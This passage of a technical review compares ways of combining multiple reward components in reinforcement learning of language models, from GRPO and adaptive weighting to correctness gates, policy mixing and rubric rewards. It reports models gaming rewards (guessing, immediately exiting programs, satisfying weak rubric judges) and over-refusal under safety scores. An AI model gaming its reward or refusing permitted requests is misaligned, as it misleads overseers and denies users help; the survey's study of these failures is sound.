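On easy problems, GRPO is more forgiving than mean-only normalization. If seven of eight responses are right, a guess gets an advantage of −2.65 even when its reward is only slightly lower than theirs. On hard problems, canceling small weights has the opposite effect. At ρ = 0.3, a policy that writes worked solutions 10% of the time is right only 3% of the time, so 78% of its groups contain no right answer. At ρ = 0.2 or below, none of the ratios tested was safe, even for the policy that began with mostly worked solutions.

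The designer may want the model to guess briefly on a problem it can't solve. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of guessing learned on hard problems can spread to problems it could have solved. The calculation treats each prompt separately, so it can't show how often that happens.

### Weights that follow the scores

If the right weight changes with the policy's ability, it may help to adjust the weights during training. Yuan and colleagues do this with Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which by default recalculates the weights after every step. For component i, let mᵢ be a running average of its score, vᵢ its running standard deviation and Δᵢ the latest change in mᵢ. Let m̄ be the average of mᵢ over all K components. With the default settings, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the method calculates

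- shortfall: Sᵢ = ln(1 + exp(5(m̄ − mᵢ)))
- volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + vᵢ/mᵢ
- progress: Pᵢ = ln(1 + exp(−5Δᵢ))
- weight: wᵢ = K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ / (sum of SVP over all components)

A component gains weight if it scores below the others, varies a lot relative to its average, or has stopped improving. The weights always average 1.

Suppose that 10% of answers are right, 95% of responses earn the format point, 95% earn the length point, and these rates are constant. If all three scores are pass/fail, the formula gives correctness a weight of 2.87 and the other two 0.07 each. A right answer that fails both the format and length checks then earns 2.87, while a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.13. With a weight of 1 on each score, the right answer would have earned 1 and the wrong answer 2.

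AMRP restored accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but at a considerable cost to the other components. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Sum out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92% | 25.58% | 56.42% | 1.38 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53% | 94.36% | 94.18% | 2.26 |
| AMRP | 60.72% | 70.19% | 69.34% | 2.00 |

The AMRP policy scores lower on the original sum than the policy trained with fixed weights, so the method changed the priorities rather than finding a better optimum for the old ones. The drop was largest on AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.8% to 32.0% but correct formatting fell from 93.4% to 42.7%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to hard problems needing longer reasoning, which runs into the token limit more often.

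Where the components conflict less, improving one barely lowers the others. For DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, AMRP raised accuracy from 15.9% to 18.6% and lowered the format and length scores by less than one point each. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to answer questions with citations, average correctness rose from 38.4 to 43.7 and citation quality from 63.7 to 74.6.

It's less clear which parts of the formula matter. Removing the shortfall, volatility or progress term left average accuracy on mathematics between 56.3% and 57.1%, still far above the result for fixed weights. Another run used the full formula but started from the weights 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 and reached 57.4%. If that run also updated its weights at every step, it differed from the 60.7% run only in the weights of the first step, so a gap of three points may be chance.

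### Discounting what the model has mastered

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a simpler signal. They standardize each component within the group, as GDPO does, and then lower its weight as its average over the batch approaches the maximum. For scores between 0 and 1, the advantage before a final batch normalization is

A = w₁(1 − m₁)^γ × d₁/σ₁ + … + wₖ(1 − mₖ)^γ × dₖ/σₖ

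mᵢ is the component's batch average. As before, d is the deviation from the group mean and σ is the group's standard deviation. The exponent γ sets the strength of the discount. At γ = 0 the method is GDPO. At γ = 1, with averages of 10% for correctness and 95% for format, correctness gets 18 times the weight of format, compared with 43 times under AMRP.

The discount γ can correct the mistake in the earlier GDPO example, where a right answer that failed the format check got −1.65 and a wrong answer that passed it got −0.62. If the whole batch has the same averages as that group, setting γ to 1 changes these advantages to +0.17 and −0.45. Wang and colleagues prove that when a response does well on one component and badly on the other, its advantage changes sign at a single value of γ, which is about 0.70 in this example.

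They tested the method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a length score that gives full marks up to 1,024 tokens and falls to zero at 2,048. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, over two or three training runs. SAW, another adaptive method, weights each component by how much it varies relative to its average.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
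| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

Of the trained models, only the saturation-aware one beat the original. Its lead over SAW is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may not be real. Two other adaptive methods, one based on reward variance and one that masks conflicting advantages, scored 40.0% and 39.5%, below plain GDPO, so changing the weights during training is not enough by itself.

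The exponent γ controls the trade-off between the components. On problems from the training dataset, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the correctness score from 0.448 to 0.540 and lowered the length score from 0.997 to 0.899. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5 models, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 cases. Responses exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them, though never more than 1.7% of responses did so. On programming tasks, the method raised the share of tests passed on three of four benchmarks, but programs with errors became more common on three.

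AMRP compares each reward component with the others, while saturation-aware reweighting compares each component with its own maximum. AMRP also sets its weights before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when every answer in a group is wrong, the division cancels the small weights on format and length. Saturation-aware reweighting applies its weights after standardizing, so they stay small. The cancellation did little visible harm in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs, where the model could already solve more than half of the test problems. When they combined AMRP with GDPO, which avoids the cancellation, accuracy was 57.2%, lower than with GRPO. No experiment compares AMRP directly with saturation-aware reweighting.

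By default, AMRP and saturation-aware reweighting give more weight to components with low scores, regardless of which component the designer cares about, so a shortcut can gain weight too. Before training in the negative-answer experiment, 0.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers were negative. If 2% were correct, AMRP would give the negative-answer component about twice the weight of correctness, and saturation-aware reweighting would weight the two almost equally. A designer can add fixed priorities to either method. When AMRP was given a fixed priority of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each auxiliary component, it reached 60.2%, no better than without the priorities, but accuracy was already the lagging component in that experiment.

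A component can also score low because its measurement is faulty. If the average length score is 0.95 and an error sets 30% of the scores to zero, the average falls to 0.67 and the apparent room for improvement grows almost sevenfold, though no response has changed. Wang and colleagues introduced this error in single training runs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Correctness ended 2.1 to 2.7 points lower than without the error when they used their method, and 5.9 points lower with GDPO, which uses fixed weights. Training normally raises correctness by about 10 to 12 points.

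Timing is a harder problem, because an adaptive weight responds only after an imbalance appears. Li and colleagues' constrained rule also changed its weight during training, but too late to bring back the worked solutions that Qwen3-4B had stopped writing. AMRP and saturation-aware reweighting succeeded with models that already solved many of the problems, so training still had correct answers to reinforce when the weights shifted.

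### Rewards that pay only for right answers

A condition acts from the first step. Liu and colleagues replaced their length score with

- 1 if the response is within 4,000 tokens and its answer is correct
- 0 otherwise

and added this to the correctness score. For a primary component with partial credit, they suggest paying the auxiliary score only when the primary score reaches a threshold.

Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). It first chooses one component as the anchor, using short separate training runs, and then multiplies the anchor's score by a factor that depends on the others. With correctness r_P as the anchor and one auxiliary component r_A, the reward is

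R = r_P × (1 + λr_A) / (1 + λ)

λ sets the value of the auxiliary component, and all the main experiments used λ = 1. When there are several auxiliary components, each has its own λ, and both sums run over all of them.

The next table gives the reward for each combination of correctness and brevity. The numbers in brackets are GRPO advantages in a group that contains one response of each kind.

| Response | Sum | Minimum | TAG, λ = 1 |
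|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.51) |
| Right and long | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.5 (+0.30) |
| Wrong and short | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.90) |
| Wrong and long | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.90) |

The minimum removes the reward that the sum gives a short wrong answer, but it discourages a long right answer just as strongly. Only the gate ranks right answers above wrong ones regardless of length.

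With equal weights, Liu and colleagues' conditional reward would give 2, 1, 0 and 0. These are twice TAG's values, and GRPO's division removes the factor of two, so the two designs are the same under GRPO, with Liu and colleagues' length weight corresponding to λ. They can differ under GDPO because it standardizes correctness and the conditional length score separately.

Li and colleagues prove that the gate reverses the outcome of their two-action model. If the worked solution has any chance of success (ρ > 0) and the two points don't always come together (η < 1), averaged GRPO updates drive the probability of the worked solution to 1 from any starting policy. The proof again pairs the outcomes of the two actions. When both actions earn both points, they tie. In the remaining pairs, the guess earns nothing and the worked solution earns 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ, so the worked solution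 never does worse. A guess that earns only the brevity point has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage can't be positive. In the simulation where the plain sum took about 10,000 updates to settle on guessing, TAG settled on worked solutions in 395. With ρ = 0.1, η = 0.95 and a less favourable start, however, TAG needed 1.2 million updates.

The experiments agree with the theorem in every setting of the main comparison.

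| Auxiliary component | Model | Pass@4, correctness only | Pass@4, TAG | Auxiliary behaviour, correctness only → TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.453 | 328 → 220 tokens |
| Under 200 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.581 | 310 → 175 tokens |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.494 | 3.6% → 3.3% negative |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.632 | 3.9% → 4.1% negative |
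| Under 60 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.325 | 0.355 | 359 → 307 ms |
| Under 60 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.593 | 0.595 | 486 → 434 ms |
| Under 3 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.325 | 0.335 | 31.8% → 31.0% exit at once |
| Under 3 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.593 | 0.585 | 25.5% → 27.7% exit at once |

TAG correctly had almost no effect on behaviour when the auxiliary component was a pure shortcut. It produced shorter solutions and faster programs when the two components were compatible. When one reward combined correctness, brevity and negative answers, TAG kept 82% of the correctness-only accuracy on the smaller model and 90% on the larger one, while the plain sum kept about 5%.

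Liu and colleagues' results are more modest, partly because their plain sum had not collapsed. The table averages five mathematics benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

| Training | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, plain length score | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, conditional length score | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, plain length score | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length score | 70.3% | 4.9% |

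Under GRPO, the condition let the model write longer responses but did not raise average accuracy. Under GDPO, accuracy rose by 1.4 points overall and by 4.6 points on AIME, and the early dip in correctness became much smaller.

The effect of the length weight also became more predictable. As Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.25, the share of long responses rose steadily. Under the condition, a short attempt that is right with probability p_short earns p_short(1 + w) on average, and a long one earns p_long. The long attempt earns more if it is over 1 + w times as likely to be right, a threshold that falls from 2 at w = 1 to 1.25 at w = 0.25. Each cut in the weight therefore makes long attempts worthwhile on more problems, without requiring the gain of 25 or 50 percentage points in the probability of being right that the plain sum requires.

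### What a condition costs

The same calculation shows that a gate doesn't put correctness strictly first. With λ = 1, a short method that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6. In Li and colleagues' example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the worked solution is right 91% of the time but earns only 0.505, because most of its right answers are long. The gate would therefore favour the less accurate method. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its only alternative to a worked solution is a guess that is right 10% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the worked solution would earn 0.84, more than the short method.

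This may be why the brevity gate lost accuracy. Pass@4 fell by 2.8 points on the smaller model and 5.3 on the larger one. Because pass@4 counts a problem as solved if any of four answers is right, it understates the drop for a typical response. Average accuracy fell by a relative 9% and 13%, which for the larger model means from 50.3% to about 44%. A smaller λ should reduce the loss, but under GRPO it can do so only in groups that contain a short right answer, a long right answer and a wrong one. In any other group the rewards take at most two values, and GRPO's normalization cancels the size of the gap between them.

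Another drawback of gating is that the model learns nothing from the auxiliary components while it fails the primary task. If a group contains no correct answer, the gate sets every reward to zero and the group produces no update, whereas with a plain sum the model would still learn the format. This matters most when the primary task depends on the auxiliary behaviour. For example, if the grader can read only well-formatted answers, a model that doesn't know the format may never earn a reward, and so may never learn the format.

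In their programming experiments, Liu and colleagues awarded the length score only if a program passed every test, but awarded a score for running without errors regardless of test results. Under GDPO, adding the error score lowered the share of programs with errors from 19.6% to 12.8%, averaged over four benchmarks, while the share of tests passed fell from 63.4% to 62.0%. A program that crashes can't pass its tests, so rewarding error-free code trains a skill required for the primary task. Programs don't need to be short to pass, so the length score is a better candidate for a condition. A policy can still exploit the error score, because a program that exits immediately also runs without errors.

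Partial credit is another way to give a policy a training signal when it fails the task. Verma first trained his Wikipedia search agent on a plain sum of five reward components. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, although the training reward had climbed to about 0.50. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting off long responses, so he doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

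He then changed the reward to

R = F + F × σ(F) × (auxiliary score)

where F, between 0 and 1, measures the overlap between the answer and the correct one, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The factor in front of the auxiliary score is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped. He argues that the gate has to be smooth so that the reward is differentiable, but policy-gradient training never differentiates the reward and needs only its value. The practical benefit is more likely the partial credit, which separates nearly right answers from hopeless ones.

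Verma's auxiliary score also contains penalties, such as the one for search cost, and a correctness condition suits these less well than it suits bonuses. Multiplying a penalty by correctness removes it from completely wrong answers, so an agent that fails anyway can make any number of useless searches without being penalized. And if the penalties on a perfect answer exceeded the other auxiliary rewards by more than 1.37, the perfect answer would earn less than a wrong one.

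A gate also makes the total reward depend more on the primary check. Fooling the grader with a wrong answer gains only the correctness point under a plain sum, but under a gate it gains the auxiliary reward as well. Even an accurate check rewards lucky guesses. On a true-or-false question with λ = 1, a short guess is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average, as much as a long answer that is always right. If the check wrongly rejects a right answer, that answer loses every component of the reward.

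Finally, a gate requires one component to take priority. Li and colleagues list tasks with several primary goals, or none, as an open problem. Requiring a response to meet several goals at once brings back the minimum rule, which very rarely gives a reward. For example, a model that meets each of three independent goals in 20% of its responses meets all three in 0.8%.

### Combining policies instead of rewards

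Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, avoid choosing a combined reward for training. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each component, plus one "negative" policy that learns to fail on at least one of them. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix tells the model which of them to act as. To write each token, the method combines their logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

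z = α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ − γz_neg

The coefficients satisfy α₁ + … + αₖ − γ = 1, where γ is unrelated to the exponent in saturation-aware reweighting. A designer can change the coefficients without retraining.

The method did well on science questions where responses were rewarded for both a correct answer and the right format. The table shows the percentage of responses with both.

| Model and test | GRPO, sum | GRPO, product | GDPO | PRISM |
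|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, ScienceQA | 54.0 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GPQA | 6.3 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ScienceQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GPQA | 21.2 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ScienceQA | 83.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GPQA | 27.5 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 28.6 |

Most of PRISM's large gain on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B came from format. On GPQA, it formatted 81.3% of responses correctly, compared with 26.3% for GDPO, but its accuracy was only 4.6 points higher (33.0% versus 28.4%). PRISM's advantage was small on the Qwen models. Liang and colleagues report an overall lead of 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but their published scores imply a lead of about 2.6.

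The product column is also relevant to conditional rewards. If both scores are pass/fail, their product equals their minimum, so a response earns nothing for format unless its answer is right. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct formatted 37.3% of responses correctly before training, 38.0% after training on the product and 77.5% after training on the sum. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, however, learned the format slightly better from the product, so withholding the format reward from wrong answers doesn't always keep a model from learning the format.

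Separate policies for the individual components can still conflict, because they all update the same shared model and their gradients can pull its parameters in different directions. Computation also grows with the number of components, because each token requires one calculation per component policy and one more for the negative policy.

PRISM also does not by itself determine which component should take priority. In Liang and colleagues' derivation, each ideal policy multiplies the original probabilities by the exponential of its reward. Combining two such policies multiplies their exponentials, which adds the rewards inside. Without the negative policy, this gives the same policy as optimizing the weighted sum with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If a bare guess earns the highest sum, equal coefficients will therefore still favour the guess. The negative policy changes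 the objective by lowering the probability of responses that fail on any component, including short wrong answers. It also lowers the probability of long correct answers, as the minimum rule does.

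## What changes when a component is a safety score or a judged criterion?

A model can earn a perfect safety score by refusing every request, so refusal corresponds to the bare guess in the two-action model. But refusal is sometimes the right response, so a designer can't simply train the model never to refuse. A gate with safety as the anchor doesn't solve the problem either, because a refusal satisfies the condition and, with λ = 1, still earns half of the maximum reward. The usual result is over-refusal, in which a model refuses requests it could have answered safely.

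### Adding, multiplying and constraining

Suppose a user asks how burglars get past a common type of door lock. The model might refuse, describe part of the technique, or explain the lock's weaknesses in general terms and recommend a stronger one. The table lists plausible helpfulness and safety scores for each response. The numbers in brackets are GRPO advantages for a group with one response of each kind.

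| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1.0 (−0.39) | 0 (−1.34) |
| Risky attempt | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 (−0.98) | 0.2 (+0.27) |
| Safe partial help | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 (+1.37) | 0.3 (+1.07) |

The sum and the product both rank safe partial help first, but the sum ranks refusal above the risky attempt and the product ranks it below. This difference matters most while the model rarely writes the partial answer. In a group of four refusals and four risky attempts, the sum gives the refusals an advantage of +1 and the attempts −1, and the product gives the opposite. A policy trained on the sum may therefore settle on refusing before it finds the partial answer, while one trained on the product may learn to make risky attempts.

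Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores penalizes severe harm more than adding them does. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a fully helpful but completely unsafe answer gets 1 under the sum, the same as a refusal, but 0 under the product. A refusal also gets 0 under the product, so when a request has no safe answer, the model has no incentive to refuse. One remedy is to give some helpfulness credit to refusals that include a reason or a safe alternative.

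*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training GPT-5 on the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score. OpenAI reports that the model was more helpful and safer than under its earlier training, which taught it either to comply or to refuse, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The safety gains were especially clear on questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. OpenAI also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning, so multiplying the scores may not account for all of the improvement.

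Constrained training treats safety as a requirement instead of something to trade. The policy maximizes average helpfulness h while keeping average safety s at or above a floor c. At each step, the algorithm

1. samples responses and scores them for helpfulness and safety
2. updates the policy on the reward h + λs
3. replaces the multiplier λ with max(0, λ + α(c − average safety)), where α sets how fast it changes

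The multiplier λ rises while safety is below the floor and falls while it is above. In the lock example, the risky attempt earns the most when λ is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.8, partial help earns the most and refusal the least, as under the product. Above 0.8, refusal earns more than the risky attempt, as under the plain sum (λ = 1).

A floor on the average safety score still permits unsafe responses. If 90% of prompts are harmless and always score 1, the policy can make the risky attempt on the remaining 10%, average 0.5 there, and still average 0.95 overall. A designer who wants protection on borderline prompts needs a separate floor for them.

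In Safe RLHF (2024), Dai and colleagues used constrained training, with one learned model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for the level beyond which a higher score on a component no longer meant a better response, and used constraints to keep the policy from pushing the component past it.

Li and colleagues based their constrained rule on the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, and it failed to prevent collapse on Qwen3-4B. On Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the rule kept accuracy above 60% when the auxiliary component was brevity, compared with about 77% when correctness was the only component. Accuracy fell to 8.1% and 6.6% when the auxiliary component was negative answers. These runs constrained brevity and negative answers, so they don't measure how well a safety floor works. But they suggest that under a safety floor, a policy that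 has learned to refuse everything may keep refusing after the multiplier reaches zero, just as Qwen3-4B kept guessing.

### Safety as a line on a checklist

Developers also reward safety through rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. For a medical prompt, the criteria might be that the response names the likely cause, lists three symptoms and advises seeing a doctor. The reward is therefore a weighted sum with dozens of components, which change with every prompt.

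A model can learn to meet more safety criteria without giving safer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics in which safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, made up 8.4% of the weight. The share of these criteria that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any criterion type. But when AI judges rated the safety of the answers without seeing the rubric, the average rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61 out of 7.

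Mahmoud and colleagues separate two causes of such failures. The judge may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important. To isolate the judge's errors, they trained on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three frontier models from different companies grade the same responses against the same criteria.

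Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge's errors at similar, rising rates. The most common error, about a third of cases, was crediting a two-part criterion when the response satisfied only one part. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of exploitation by giving the judge known biases.

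Using a stronger judge didn't correct the rubric's flaws. After medical training with the strong judge, the reference models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The table shows their ratings without the rubric.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
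| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These rubrics mostly reward completeness. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that require something to be present, and the share of these the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Only 8.6% was on criteria about accuracy or things to avoid, and performance on those fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it might mislead.

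The preference for the original model may be somewhat overstated, because Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges who had no rubric to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The preference was weaker on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where it appeared on 407 of the 718 prompts for which both sets of judges had a clear favourite. Each setting had only one training run.

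Criteria that penalize faults can bring a rubric closer to human judgement. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) compared rubric scores for sets of search results with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs. Scores from the full rubric matched the human verdicts 79.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the negative criteria were removed. But when criteria are summed, a response can offset a penalty by earning more points on other criteria.

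### Cheap criteria and vetoes

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the same problem to the addition itself. Its test, run before any training, measured how a summed rubric reward changed when a model's answers to 300 clinical cases were edited. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its most important recommendation, name one more relevant item without analysing it, and still score higher.

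When the experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on summed medical rubrics, its behavior followed this incentive. Coverage, the HealthBench score under the benchmark's detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

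The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has two independent criteria worth one point each, a hard one that 20% of responses meet and an easy one that 50% meet. Raising the easy criterion's rate to 100% adds an average of 0.5 points under a sum but only 0.2 under grouping, because a response must also meet the hard criterion to earn any points. Once every response meets the easy criterion, raising the hard criterion's rate from 20% to 40% adds 0.2 points under a sum and 0.4 under grouping.

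Each group also has a veto, a written condition such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the response contains. In the edited answers, adding a needless high-risk test raised the summed reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with vetoes by 5.8.

The table shows the results of training on different versions of the medical reward, averaged over three runs for each trained model.

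| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall judgement of the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups without vetoes | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with vetoes (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

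Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it, so length alone can't explain the loss. The vetoes added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Avoiding a separate reward for each criterion seems to matter more than the rule that replaces it.

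None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its original level. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so a response can make up for failing one group of criteria by satisfying another. After training with it, answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. Merging all the criteria into a single group avoids this compensation, but in about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses, every response then received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them.

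The effect of adding criteria also depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered there too.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports that, with the criteria and the judge's marks held fixed, neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the evaluation of answers. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but the test only scored existing answers. A policy in training writes new answers and can learn to favour those that a particular rule scores too highly, so a flaw that hardly affects an evaluation can still ruin a training run. *LongTraceRL* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Giving rubric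 credit only to correct answers led to an average benchmark score of 59.0, compared with 57.1 when every answer could receive it.

### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still sums the criteria but removes a random share of them at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only on the steps that include that criterion.

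If the method drops each criterion with probability f, a response's average lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, shrinks to 1 − f times its original size. The variance that dropout adds to that lead is

f(1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + … + wₖ²dₖ²)

where d is again the response's deviation from the group mean on a criterion. Suppose two responses are each one point ahead of the group, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth a tenth of a point each. With f = 0.5, both keep an average lead of 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for the first response and 0.16 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of tricks that exploit one criterion, though they present this as an intuition and not an established mechanism.

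They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the model's answers to separate benchmark questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model without dropout, the medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept climbing to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

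| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B model fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. At 60% dropout, the medical score was 27.7%, below the score with no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. A method that gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ scored even lower, at 27.0%.

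The medical gains may partly be chance, since Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The exception is the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. The lower score is about the same as the score without dropout. The larger gains in science are harder to explain by variation of this size.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because when one is dropped, another can still reward the same trick. If three criteria ask for the same thing, independent 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested block dropout, which removes similar criteria together. In all but one pair of runs, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with the stronger judge than independent dropout did, and in the remaining pair it scored 1.1 points lower. The largest gain again came from the 4B medical model.

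*DRACO* (2026) trains agents on long tasks and drops criteria less randomly, removing those that almost every group of responses already passes. These criteria hardly affect GRPO's advantages anyway, so dropping them should do little to reduce exploitation.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tested dropout independently on Qwen3-4B. Late in training, dropout scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than the plain sum on four benchmarks in chat, science and medicine. Their own method sorts criteria into a few topics and normalizes each topic separately, as GDPO does with components. It did better in chat and science, with gains of 3.6 to 9.0 points, and about as well as dropout in medicine. Averaging the topic scores without normalizing them did worse than the plain sum, because the topics that varied most dominated.

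Xia and colleagues also found that, in chat training, the overall rubric score kept rising while the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell. Their method reduced this loss, and its final answers were 13% shorter than those from the plain sum. Even with the plain sum, the model finished well above its starting score on all four benchmarks, so these runs show a partial loss of quality during training but no fall below the original model.

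The main evidence against dropout comes from runs in which Li and colleagues left the auxiliary component out of half the groups. This prevented the negative-answer shortcut in Qwen3-4B but did not help when the auxiliary component was brevity. The model's accuracy there was 20.3%, no better than under the plain sum. When they combined correctness, brevity and negative answers, dropout did exactly as badly as the sum on both Qwen models.

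The difference may depend on how much the policy can gain by cheating. Before normalization, dropout leaves the average ranking of responses unchanged, so a shortcut that earns the highest total under the full rubric still does so on average under dropout. With about 30 criteria, as in the medical rubrics, a trick that satisfies a few of them may bring only a small advantage, and the added noise could be enough to suppress it. With two or three components, one shortcut can earn half the reward or more.

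## How can exploitation be told from an ordinary trade-off?

When two goals conflict, improving one may mean giving up some of the other, and the designer may have chosen weights that favour this exchange. A fall in one component therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy has exploited its reward. Telling exploitation from a trade-off requires knowing which losses were avoidable and what the designer wanted.

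### The Pareto front

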